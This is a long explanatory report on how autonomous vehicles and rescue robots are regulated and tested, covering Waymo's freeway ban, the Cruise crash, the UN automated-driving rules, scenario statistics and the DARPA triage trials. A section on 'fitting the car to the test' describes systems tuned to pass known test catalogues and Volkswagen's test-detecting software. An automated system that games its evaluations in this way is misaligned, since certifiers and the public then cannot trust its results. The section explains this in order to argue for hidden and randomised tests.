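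Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, and both appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand, and Waymo had already completed the software update for it on 6 November. The other concerns closed freeway lanes and still had no permanent remedy on 30 November. For now, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways, which is crude but doesn't rely on the software recognising anything new.

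Driverless cars have also mishandled school buses. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had worked, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. US law lets a manufacturer decide that its own remedy is adequate and leaves the regulator to check afterwards, but California has now reversed that order for freeways, so the regulator checks first.

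### How the crash record and the ban can both be right

Waymo's overall safety figures are very good, and they cover too many miles for luck to be a plausible explanation. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Potter also cites Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. An earlier study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer for bodily injury.

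None of this contradicts the DMV. The freeway incidents of October and November caused no injuries or collisions, according to Waymo, so a count of injury crashes would not include them. They also happened after the period the analysis covers. Waymo began offering public freeway rides only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were presumably on city streets.

Even if the entries had caused crashes, an average would have hidden them, because it weights each kind of scene by how often the cars meet it:

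**overall crash rate = (share of ordinary miles × crash rate there) + (share of rare-scene miles × crash rate there)**

Suppose, with invented rates, that human drivers would have had 4 injury crashes per million miles. That comes to 1,080 crashes over 270 million miles, and an 82% reduction leaves about 194. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000, or 27,000 miles, ran through a closure or an emergency scene, and that Waymo's cars were ten times as likely as human drivers to crash there. Over those miles, we would expect 0.1 crashes from human drivers and about 1 from Waymo's cars. The overall reduction would fall from 82% to 81.9%. If Waymo's cars were a hundred times as likely to crash there, it would still be 81%.

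The average can therefore support the claim that replacing an average driver with a Waymo car should prevent injuries overall, on the mix of roads where Waymo collected the miles. That is a strong reason to leave the cars on city streets, as the DMV has done. But the average is very little evidence about whether a car will stay out of a lane where somebody is laying asphalt, and crashes avoided elsewhere don't protect the workers there.

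Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". With more than half a million rides a week, eleven closed-lane incidents in under six weeks are rare per ride, even considering that only some rides use freeways. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, and the DMV's statement does not compare Waymo with them. A ban could also lead to more crashes if passengers switch to human-driven cars that crash more often. Waymo's safety committee had restricted freeway driving in April and May, and in November the company went further than California required.

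The absence of collisions is only limited evidence of safety. If each entry into a closed lane had a one-in-five chance of a collision, there would still be about a 9% chance of eleven entries without one. The cars' mistakes are also less isolated than those of human drivers, because the cars share software and can be expected to respond alike to the same cones. On 18 May, seven of them made the same kind of error.

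### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company at the time. The car braked, struck her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the side of the road with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

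In January 2024, Cruise published a root-cause analysis it had commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent, together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent found that the software had lost accurate track of the woman and placed her at the side of the car at the moment of impact, when she was in front of it. The software therefore classified the event as a side collision, for which the programmed response was to pull out of traffic. After a frontal collision, the car would have stayed where it was. A side camera still had the woman's legs in view, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them as part of a person.

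Pulling over was the car's minimum-risk action. It would have been sensible after a light sideswipe, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. The software carried out the action as designed, but chose it using a mistaken account of the collision, so the error carried over into the fallback. A simpler rule, never to move after an impact until a person has looked, would have prevented the dragging, but more cars would block lanes after trivial bumps.

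Exponent also concluded that an attentive driver might not have known exactly what the car had hit, but would have known it had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out. The Cruise software selected one explanation for the impact and acted on it.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change what the software did after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

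### What firefighters, police and ambulance crews report

Two months before that collision, San Francisco's fire department told state regulators that it had logged 55 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. Its reports described cars that stopped in front of fire engines or drove into scenes where crews were working. The regulators voted to expand the robotaxi service anyway.

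Such a count cannot give an error rate, because crews write a report when something goes wrong and have no reason to record a car that moved aside properly. It does capture harm that crash statistics omit. A car that halts in front of an ambulance injures nobody directly, but the patient waits longer. On Interstate 280, the officer focused on one robotaxi when the whole line of traffic needed attention.

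Texas tightened its robotaxi rules in 2026 after robotaxis there had blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The University of California, Berkeley is surveying ambulance, fire and police crews about their experience of responding around autonomous vehicles (EMS1's *Survey asks EMS, fire and police* (2026)). The survey may provide better evidence because crews can also describe encounters that went well.

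### What California and Texas now require

California's DMV adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, and their emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*). Under these provisions, a company must answer a call from emergency officials within 30 seconds (California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Officials can also send an electronic message marking an "avoidance area", and the company must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

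Cars already inside the restricted area must leave, and a company that violates the restriction risks limits on its permit or suspension (Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). The restriction lasts as long as the official specifies. Companies must also support first responders' training and give them a plan for dealing with the vehicles, including how to remove one from the road (Inside Global Tech). Since July, police have been able to issue a formal notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

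If the fire service has already told the company to keep its cars out of an avoidance area, the software doesn't have to interpret a burning building or police cordon there that it might fail to recognize. This works well for a scene that stays in one place for an hour. It works poorly for a traffic break, because a patrol car moving at 30 miles per hour covers a mile in the two minutes the company has to pass on the instruction. It also doesn't help in the first minutes of an emergency, before anyone has had time to draw an area on a map. The rules had been in force for months when Waymo's cars entered the closed lanes in October and November.

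The two-minute limit also covers only the time the company takes to direct its fleet. A car in heavy traffic may take much longer to leave.

The DMV asks permit applicants to describe their safety case. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explains that the description should show how the evidence supports the argument, but that companies need not submit all the evidence, which may be "highly technical and voluminous". It also struck the word "completed" from the definition of a safety case, since a company must keep refining its case as the system changes, which is realistic for software that changes every few weeks. But a regulator who reads a description of the evidence has to trust the company's choice of what to describe, and the November order was partly a response to corrective measures that had not worked.

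The DMV also no longer requires companies to report every time a test driver switches off the automated system, because those reports had not produced meaningful safety insights. Companies instead report takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. A test driver might grab the wheel because the car is heading between two cones, even though nothing in the system has broken. If companies read "malfunction" narrowly, the reports could leave out misreadings of context like those that led to the freeway ban.

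California's new rules also allow heavy driverless trucks on the state's roads (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). In an emergency, officials may send these trucks on detours outside their normal routes (California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, 2025), so a truck may have to drive on unfamiliar roads in abnormal conditions.

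Texas used to let companies run driverless cars with little state approval. New rules under Senate Bill 2807 of 2025 require a licence and an emergency response plan, and the law lets the state suspend or restrict an operator whose vehicles endanger the public. As EMS1 summarises them, the rules rely on licences and plans rather than a deadline in seconds like California's. A plan can cover more situations than a deadline, but a fire chief can't check compliance with it just by timing the response.

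### What remote staff can do

Both states' rules assume that someone at the company can be reached. California distinguishes between remote drivers, who steer and brake the car from a distance, and remote assistants, who give the car information or advice while its software keeps driving. It took both definitions from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Companies with cars in public service must meet the same training and qualification requirements for these staff as companies still testing (California DMV).

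Remote assistance is a form of human review, but on a freeway there is little time for it. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers 29 metres a second, so it reaches a possible closure detected 200 metres ahead in about 7 seconds. If a remote assistant needs 10 seconds to open the video and understand it, the car will already be 90 metres past the first cone when the answer arrives. At 25 miles per hour, the car takes 18 seconds to travel the same 200 metres, so the assistant can answer in time. Slowing down early, as the June update was meant to make the cars do, therefore gives assistants time to help and makes a collision less severe. This works only if the car detects something unusual, so it doesn't help when the car misclassifies a closed lane as open.

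Waymo's June measures also made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a construction zone. This help comes after the car has misread the scene, when staff are trying to get it out from among workers and machinery.

Requests for remote help also tend to come all at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo's cars stopped at intersections. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, but the spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. The second rescue crew in the drone example had the same problem, because there was one reviewer for two alerts. A company that staffs its remote centre for an ordinary evening can meet every response-time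 target that evening but fall behind in a blackout or an earthquake, when fire engines most need clear streets.

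## Certification by scenario in automated driving

California's freeway order, as reported, did not specify a test for Waymo's cars to pass. A new United Nations regulation on automated driving describes in more detail the evidence of safety that manufacturers should provide. It calls for results from staged and simulated scenarios, but also for much other evidence, because scenarios can only cover situations that somebody has thought to describe.

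### The regulation and its legal status

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, approved two closely related texts. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. There are two because countries certify vehicles differently. Draft UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and these countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each government that signed the underlying agreement is expected to start putting some or all of the text into national law, or to explain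 in writing why it can't.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that opt out. Guidance on how to apply it could follow in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules (*Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

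Under both texts, an automated car should be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that the principle is sound but needs objective criteria, because nobody can compare a car with a hypothetical person. The draft it reviewed also required the car to respond properly to emergency vehicles and to handle the limits of its operational domain, with a minimum-risk action if necessary.

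### What the assessor examines

Japan's representative, who co-chairs the group that drafted both texts, told the forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A scenario result is therefore mainly evidence for the safety case, and the assessor often has no fixed score to compare it with.

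A manufacturer that claims its driverless taxi is safe on motorways at night draws its tests from a *scenario catalogue*, an organised collection of situations such as merging traffic, a stopped lorry or a lane closed for repairs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal for the guidance document, under which the scenarios for an assessor's own tests depend on the driving feature, its operational domain and the safety case. Other rules fix more in advance. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the text on EUR-Lex, set parameters for the relevant traffic scenarios. China has drafted a national standard with standardised test scenarios, as 王 (2026) reports in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. A fixed list makes it easier to compare two manufacturers' cars, but it also lets both manufacturers know what to prepare for.

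The manufacturer runs most of its scenarios in simulation, where a crash does no damage. It then has to show that the simulator is credible, for instance that wet cones become visible in simulated headlights at the same distance as in real ones. On a test track, engineers can repeat a closure exactly, with real cones and a dummy worker, but only a few times a day. Tests on public roads expose the taxi to situations nobody staged, but they are the hardest to check because an assessor can't recreate the same traffic.

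An audit of the manufacturer's safety management checks whether the company would notice a problem and fix it. For example, it checks who reads near-miss reports and whether that person can delay a software release. The draft rules require periodic independent audits, both internal and external, throughout the vehicle's life cycle, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The assessor also reviews the safety case, which must link the test results to the claim about motorways at night. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation a safety case could become an unreviewed "self-attestation". This is a particular risk in the United States, where NHTSA mostly investigates after vehicles are on the road.

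Monitoring begins once the taxis carry passengers. The draft that Consumer Reports reviewed has three tiers of reporting: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. Vehicles must also carry equipment that records safety-relevant data (Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*).

In October 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa, according to summaries of working papers from GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Japan raised a problem with "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. It is hard to see how these systems reach a decision, and investigators may struggle to reproduce it. In a more conventional design, an assessor can check the log to see whether the software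 registered a closed lane. With an end-to-end system, the assessor may see only that the taxi changed lanes before the cones, possibly because it was following the car in front.

### From a sentence to a single test

Engineers build a scenario in three steps, which *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) lists from most to least abstract. The first, a *functional* scenario, describes the situation in words: "At night, a road crew has closed the right-hand lane of a motorway with cones, and a worker is standing in the closed lane."

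A *logical* scenario expresses the description as parameters, each with a range and, ideally, a distribution showing how often each value occurs. The taxi approaches at 80 to 110 km/h, the cones stand 10 to 40 metres apart, rain falls at 0 to 10 millimetres per hour, and the worker is 20 to 150 metres beyond the first cone.

A *concrete* scenario has one value for each parameter: 95 km/h, cones 30 metres apart, 4 millimetres of rain and a worker 60 metres in. Engineers can now run it, but they also need a criterion for success, for example that the taxi leaves the lane before the first cone and passes the worker at no more than 50 km/h.

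The first step limits what the other two can produce. Varying the rain or cone spacing in this scenario will never produce a traffic break. If nobody describes one in words, the taxi can pass every test in the catalogue and still try to overtake the police during one.

### Why nobody can test every combination

A realistic closure needs more than four parameters. The engineers might add the lighting, the density of traffic, the number of missing cones, the worker's clothing, the position of a parked lorry and the curve of the road. With ten parameters and five values for each, the number of concrete scenarios is

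**5¹⁰ = 9,765,625**

A track crew that staged 20 of these scenarios a day would need more than 1,300 years to cover one sentence in the catalogue. In simulation, 1,000 computers each running one scenario a minute would finish in a week. But ten more parameters would raise the total to about 95 trillion scenarios, and the same computers would need about 181,000 years.

One way to reduce the testing load is random sampling, in which a computer draws each value from its distribution. If the distributions match real roads, the share of failures in the sample estimates the share to expect in use. However, random sampling wastes tests on easy cases, and Hodge and colleagues note that it works poorly with many parameters and doesn't target rare situations.

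*Pairwise combination* assumes that many failures need only two unusual conditions at once, such as heavy rain and widely spaced cones. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, or 1,125 in total. Each test covers 45 of these, and a well-chosen set of fewer than 50 tests can cover them all, whereas testing every combination of all ten parameters would take 9.8 million. However, the method may miss failures that need three conditions, because any three parameters have 125 combinations of values and 50 tests can include at most 40% of them. Such failures are plausible on a building site. Hodge and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that causes a hazard only if other obstacles stand in particular places.

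A third method searches for failures. The computer runs some scenarios, measures how close the taxi came to the worker in each, keeps the ones with the smallest gap, alters them slightly and runs them again. After many rounds it may find a collision that random sampling would have needed millions of attempts to produce. Hodge and colleagues describe an evolutionary search of this kind that found failures in obstacle avoidance that manual and random testing often missed. Other teams have used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which changes cause failures, though this can take millions of rounds of training.

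Search is good at finding dangerous combinations, but it provides very little information about how often a taxi will encounter them. A manufacturer that finds 40 collisions this way can work on fixing them, but it still has no estimate of its failure rate.

### What a run of clean tests proves

To estimate a failure rate, the manufacturer has to go back to random sampling. If a system completes a series of independent trials without a failure, statisticians use the *rule of three* to put an upper limit on its failure rate with 95% confidence:

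**upper limit on failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of failure-free trials**

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the manufacturer can say with about 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average would have only a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 5%, chance of passing all 3,000, and a system with a higher failure rate would have an even smaller chance. If one trial fails, the manufacturer needs about 4,700 trials in total to establish the same limit.

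Whether a misreading rate of 0.1% is acceptable depends on how often the situation comes up. At that rate, a fleet that passes 500 lane closures a day could still misread one every two days on average. To lower the limit to one in a million, the manufacturer would need 3 million trials without a misreading. In practice, that means using simulation and placing a good deal of trust in the simulator.

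The rule also requires the trials to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 300 different closures, each run ten times with the same software. If a repeat almost always gives the same result as the first run, the 3,000 trials provide little more evidence than 300 would, and the limit is closer to 1%.

More seriously, the limit applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. If the engineers drew all their closures from dry nights on straight roads, 3,000 clean trials provide no evidence about a closure on a wet bend. The manufacturer needs a record of how real closures vary, much as designers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems rely on encounter models built from recorded flights.

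Strictly, test results also apply only to the software version tested. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) notes that updates change a system's behaviour in ways that periodic certification cannot track. A manufacturer that ships an update every few weeks can rerun its simulations each time, but it can hardly repeat months of track and road tests. It has to argue that the old results still hold, and the strength of that argument depends on how well it understands what the update changed.

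### How many scenes will be new

The rule of three can't reveal how much of the real world is missing from the catalogue. For that, a manufacturer can use the Good-Turing estimate, which the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed out of their wartime codebreaking. It uses the number of types of scene that turn up exactly once in a set of recordings:

**share of new scenes of an unseen type ≈ types recorded exactly once ÷ scenes recorded**

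Suppose the manufacturer's cars have recorded 10,000 roadwork and emergency scenes, and analysts have sorted them into types. Some types, such as a single lane closed with cones, appear thousands of times. Another 120 types, such as a horse loose beside a crashed trailer, appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next scene is of an unseen type is 120 ÷ 10,000, or 1.2%. At that rate, a fleet that meets 500 such scenes a day would meet about six of an unseen type, on average.

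Recordings can help estimate how often the fleet will meet types of scene they don't contain. If we remove one of the 10,000 scenes at random, there is a 1.2% chance that its type is missing from the other 9,999, because only 120 scenes were the sole example of their type. The chance that the next scene the fleet meets is of a new type is also about 1.2%, provided it comes from the same roads and seasons.

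The share of scenes that count as new can range from almost all, if analysts treat every arrangement of cones as its own type, to almost none, if they put every closure into one type. They should separate scenes that call for different behaviour. This takes judgement, and a manufacturer that wants a low share of new scenes has a reason to use broad categories. An assessor could ask to see the sorting rules before looking at the result.

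A cautious car may handle an unseen type of scene safely, for example by slowing down for the horse even though it has never encountered one. Unseen types may still carry the larger risk. Suppose the taxi has passed 3,000 trials drawn from the known types, so that it fails in at most 0.1% of those scenes, or about one failure every two days. If it also fails in one in ten scenes of an unseen type, the six new scenes a day add 0.6 failures a day, which is more than the upper limit for all 494 familiar ones. Further tests on the known types would not reduce the failures from unseen types.

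### Unknown hazardous scenarios in ISO 21448

The vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 divides all scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them. Area 1 scenarios are known and safe, area 2 known and hazardous, area 3 unknown and hazardous, and area 4 unknown and safe.

If nobody has thought of a road closure that a car would misread, that scenario starts in area 3. It moves to area 2 when an engineer discovers it, and to area 1 when a software change fixes it. The developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. According to Hodge and colleagues' summary of the standard, developers look for triggering conditions under clause 7, verify the system's behaviour in known scenarios under clause 10, and validate it in unknown scenarios under clause 11.

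Nobody can write a test for a situation they haven't thought of, so developers address Clause 11 with methods that don't require them to, such as long drives on public roads and simulations with randomised conditions. Any situation these methods reveal is then known, so the size of area 3 can only be estimated. The Good-Turing figure can help with this estimate, but it counts unseen scenes of every kind, including those in area 4.

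Learned components make scenario-based certification harder, but Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that much of the difficulty comes from the open world in which automated cars drive. A car controlled entirely by handwritten rules would also meet situations its developers had not foreseen. Replacing a neural network with something easier to inspect would help an assessor understand a failure, but it would not reduce the number of situations the car could meet.

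### Edge cases written by AI

Language models are trained on descriptions of many unusual events, so researchers have begun using them to propose scenarios that engineers might not think of. Hodge and colleagues, at the University of York, built a system that does this on a laptop. They give a language model the safety requirements and descriptions of the machine and its surroundings, and it writes a scenario. A second language model criticises the scenario so that the system can refine it. A simulator then runs the scenario and measures how the machine performs. If the scenario exposes a weakness, the system generates similar ones; otherwise it tries something different. Afterwards it groups the results to show which conditions lead to which weaknesses, and engineers can cite this record in the safety case.

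In simulation, the York system produced more edge cases and found hazards at a higher rate than the baseline methods. Running it locally is cheap and keeps the data private, so a small company could use it. The simulator's feedback is probably the most valuable part, because without it the model would generate scenarios with no evidence that they are difficult.

The scenarios in the study are layouts of obstacles, waypoints and goals for a machine to navigate, and are quite different from a night-time crash scene with three fire engines and a police officer waving a torch. The simulator can represent only the objects and behaviour that somebody has programmed into it. If it has no model of an officer's hand signals, the test will omit them even if the language model describes them perfectly. The second model is also a limited check on realism, because it may well have been trained on much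 the same text as the first and have the same gaps.

Hodge and colleagues describe one system that turns crash reports and road diagrams into dangerous scenarios, but it needs reports of accidents that have already happened. Another system converts a written description of an operational domain into simulated traffic scenes, although people may have to correct some of them by hand.

The share of generated scenarios that expose failures does not measure risk on the road. If an AI generator finds failures in 30% of its scenarios, that doesn't mean the car fails in 30% of real scenes, because the generator is designed to search for failures. If it finds none in 3,000 attempts, the rule of three can't be used to bound the car's failure rate on the road, because the generator did not draw scenarios in proportion to how often they occur there. Such a tool should be used to move scenarios from area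 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous).

### Fitting the car to the test

A manufacturer that knows the catalogue can build a car that passes it and is no better anywhere else. US regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen had deliberately done something like this with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. A manufacturer can also do this without intending to cheat. Engineers run the catalogue, find that the taxi fails 30 scenarios, add similar ones to the training data and repeat until it passes every one. Each correction may improve the taxi, but the final pass rate no longer predicts how it will do with scenes it wasn't trained on. AI-generated edge cases have the same problem if the manufacturer uses the same set for both training and testing.

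Tuning a car to the scenario catalogue does little harm where the catalogue represents real roads well, because a taxi tuned to handle common lane closures will handle most of the closures it meets. The harm occurs in rare scenes, where the catalogue has few examples and certifiers most need to know whether the car has understood the situation or only matched it to a familiar one.

Assessors can respond with tests the manufacturer hasn't seen. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that SAE International proposed in April 2026 letting assessors identify scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for additional tests. Assessors could also vary the starting conditions and parameter ranges, at the edge of the operational domain or even outside it. Tests outside the domain matter most for context misreading, since they show what the taxi does when it should detect that the manufacturer's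 claims no longer apply.

Hidden tests are few, however. If an assessor stages 20 on a track and the taxi fails one scene in 100, the chance of seeing a failure is about 18%. For a 95% chance, the assessor would need about 300 tests. A short series can expose a taxi that has been crudely tuned to the catalogue's scenarios, but it will usually miss a moderate weakness.

The proposals also limit how much the assessor can surprise the manufacturer. Under SAE's wording, the assessor tells the manufacturer which scenarios are missing, and the manufacturer supplies the evidence under agreed protocols. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes what happens if a system appears to fail one of the assessor's own tests. The manufacturer sees the results and runs the same test itself. If it gets the same outcome, it develops a remedy, and if not, the two sides discuss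 the difference. This is fair to the manufacturer, because test equipment can be wrong, but a hidden scenario is no longer hidden after its first use.

Tests with random parameters stay useful for longer than fixed tests. If a computer picks a new speed, cone spacing and worker position for each run, the manufacturer can't tune the taxi to one arrangement, and in simulation the assessor can do thousands of runs. The taxi has to cope with the whole range of values, and whether it can is close to what the certifier wants to know. But random values only vary scenes that somebody has already described, so this method can catch a taxi tuned to particular tests and still miss one tuned to the catalogue's scene types.

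Unlike scenario tests, reports from cars in service cover scenes that nobody wrote in advance, but they are only as informative as the events they include. Consumer Reports wants companies to state whether a car was outside its operational domain, whether it began a minimum-risk action and whether remote staff were helping. These details would help an assessor distinguish a misread scene from an unavoidable collision. Consumer Reports also wants companies to report the number of miles driven, because a crash count means little without it.

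Near misses could give earlier warning than crashes. The European Commission presented research in October on indicators such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, using a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance indicator scored 0.883, meaning that, given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, it would rate the crash as riskier about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The indicator may work less well for misread closures. A taxi driving down an empty lane behind a row of cones has plenty of room ahead, so the indicator would show nothing wrong until a worker or a lorry appeared.

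Someone also has to act on the reports. Nolte and colleagues argue that evidence against an assumption made during development should trigger a new evaluation and, in severe cases, keep the whole fleet off the road until the company has dealt with the problem. The Commission's October list of possible amendments includes an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures and explicit links between in-service findings and both corrective action and a review of the approval.

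## Test courses for rescue robots and casualty triage

A test-track crew can stage a motorway closure only a few times a day, so evidence builds up slowly. To test rescue robots, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses small tasks that a robot can repeat ten or thirty times in a row. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, simulates whole disasters instead. In the November 2026 final of its Triage Challenge, robots and drones worked through the aftermath of a mock tornado with 54 casualties.

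### How the NIST tests work

NIST defines a standard test method as an agreed way to measure what a robot can do. Users, developers and test administrators develop each method together, and the standards body ASTM International publishes it. Each method isolates one requirement so testers can directly compare results from different sites. The equipment, called the apparatus, is an inexpensive imitation of a real task. NIST wants it to be easy to build in any country and to let testers make the task harder for the robot in steps.

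NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* (2021) includes a driving test in which the robot follows a 24-metre line to the end, steers around an obstacle 1.2 metres wide and gets back on the line. The tester circles each successful lap on a form and strikes out each failed one. The dexterity tasks in the same publication include inserting, rotating and extracting objects, with nine repetitions of each kind of task. ASTM (2023) publishes an endurance test in which the robot runs continuously over rough but reproducible terrain. Jacoff's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022) tests vision with 30 repetitions on a chart of Landolt rings, the circles with a gap that opticians use.

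More than 20 tests typically apply to any one robot, according to NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots*. The robot's configuration must stay the same for all of them, so a manufacturer can't fit a heavy arm for the dexterity tasks and remove it for the stairs. The operator works out of sight and earshot of the robot, as they would outside a collapsed building. NIST uses expert operators to measure the robot's best performance, and a fire service can then score its own staff against it.

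### From repetitions to a reliability figure

The form for the driving test states how many repetitions a robot needs to show 80% reliability with 80% confidence. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed in the long run. Confidence of 80% means that a robot with reliability below 80% has at most a 20% chance of passing.

Suppose a robot that succeeds in exactly 80% of attempts makes eight of them. The chance that all eight succeed is

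**0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17**

Eight successes without a failure are enough because 0.8⁸ is about 17%, which is below 20%, but seven are too few because 0.8⁷ is about 21%. The rule of three for failure-free trials comes from the same calculation at 95% confidence.

NIST asks for somewhat more: at least 10 repetitions with no faults, 20 with one fault or 30 with three. If the tester fixed the number of repetitions in advance, 8, 14 and 27 would be enough. The larger numbers make sense if the tester may continue after a fault, because the robot then gets three chances to pass. A robot with exactly 80% reliability has a 10.7% chance of passing at 10 repetitions, another 2.9% at 20 and another 5.9% at 30, for a total of 19.5%, just inside the limit. With checkpoints at 8, 14 and 27, the same robot would pass more than a quarter of the time.

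Eighty percent reliability is a modest standard, since a robot that gets stuck on one staircase in five meets it. In a search that requires five different tasks in a row, a robot with exactly 80% reliability on each completes all five only about 33% of the time. Showing 99% reliability at the same confidence would take 161 repetitions without a fault, which is tedious but possible on a 24-metre line.

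### What the tests leave out

In these tests, a person drives the robot and interprets its camera picture. A good result on the ring chart means that the operator can see fine detail through the camera. It doesn't show whether software would recognise that detail as a hand under rubble. This omission is reasonable for a remotely driven robot, because the operator does the recognising, but mistaken recognition is the main risk with a drone that labels trapped people and firefighters by itself. Tests of driving, dexterity, vision and endurance also can't show whether a machine would detect that it had entered a place it was not built for.

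Testers can make a test more like a real search by combining the tasks. RoboCup (2021), an international robotics competition, describes a 400-square-metre maze built from the standard tests, in which ground robots and drones had to find simulated victims with signs of life and map the surroundings. But every team can still build the maze's parts and practise on them at home. NIST relies heavily on such competitions to refine its apparatus, then validates the test methods in exercises at responders' training sites.

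### Staged mass-casualty scenes

Triage means deciding quickly which patients need care first. At a mass-casualty scene, a few medics have to do this for dozens of people. DARPA wants robots and drones to find and assess casualties for the medics.

The first event of DARPA's Triage Challenge, in September 2024, had three courses: a battlefield, a convoy ambush and an airplane crash. Teams had 20 to 30 minutes on a course to report every casualty's vital signs and injuries in real time, while keeping their machines at least one metre away from the casualties, according to DARPA's *Challenge Event 1*. They did not have to report where each casualty was. For the next phase, DARPA planned to require full autonomy and accurate locations, and to add casualties who walked about or whose condition changed.

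DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* recounts that teams at the September 2025 event faced darkness, degraded sensing, moving obstacles and rugged ground, and had to work with human medics. DARPA scored each run by adding up the injury components a team identified correctly and subtracting penalties for wrong submissions. Without the penalties, a machine that reported every possible injury for every casualty would score well but be useless to a medic.

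Teams can prepare in simpler settings. One team began in a controlled environment to find problems it would need to fix as it scaled up its system, according to the University of Pittsburgh's news site (Pittwire, 2024).

### The 2026 final

The DARPA Triage Challenge final took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in College Station, Texas. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, describes the scene as an open-air market just after a tornado. Some casualties were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements or slumped in cars, while others lay on the ground or walked around asking for help.

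DARPA split the final into two parts, which DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* calls lanes. The first had four separate tests, or "gates", each with a score from 0 to 100:

- **Find and locate:** machines searched for casualties for 15 minutes. Early finds earned more points, and each false alarm cost points.
- **Rapid triage:** machines had five minutes to identify the severely injured. DARPA gave teams the casualties' positions, so that a poor search could not spoil the result.
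- **Trauma assessment:** machines reported the type of injury and the body region, how responsive the casualty was, and how urgently they needed evacuation.
- **Vital signs:** in this optional gate, machines estimated heart and breathing rates from a distance.

Teams that passed the gates with full autonomy went on to the second lane, where their machines worked alongside medics in smoke, fire and poor light. Half the score for this lane depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and classified casualties before they "expired". Another 20% depended on the share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated in time. The remaining 30% covered evacuation, split equally between setting the right priorities and choosing the right people for the first vehicles.

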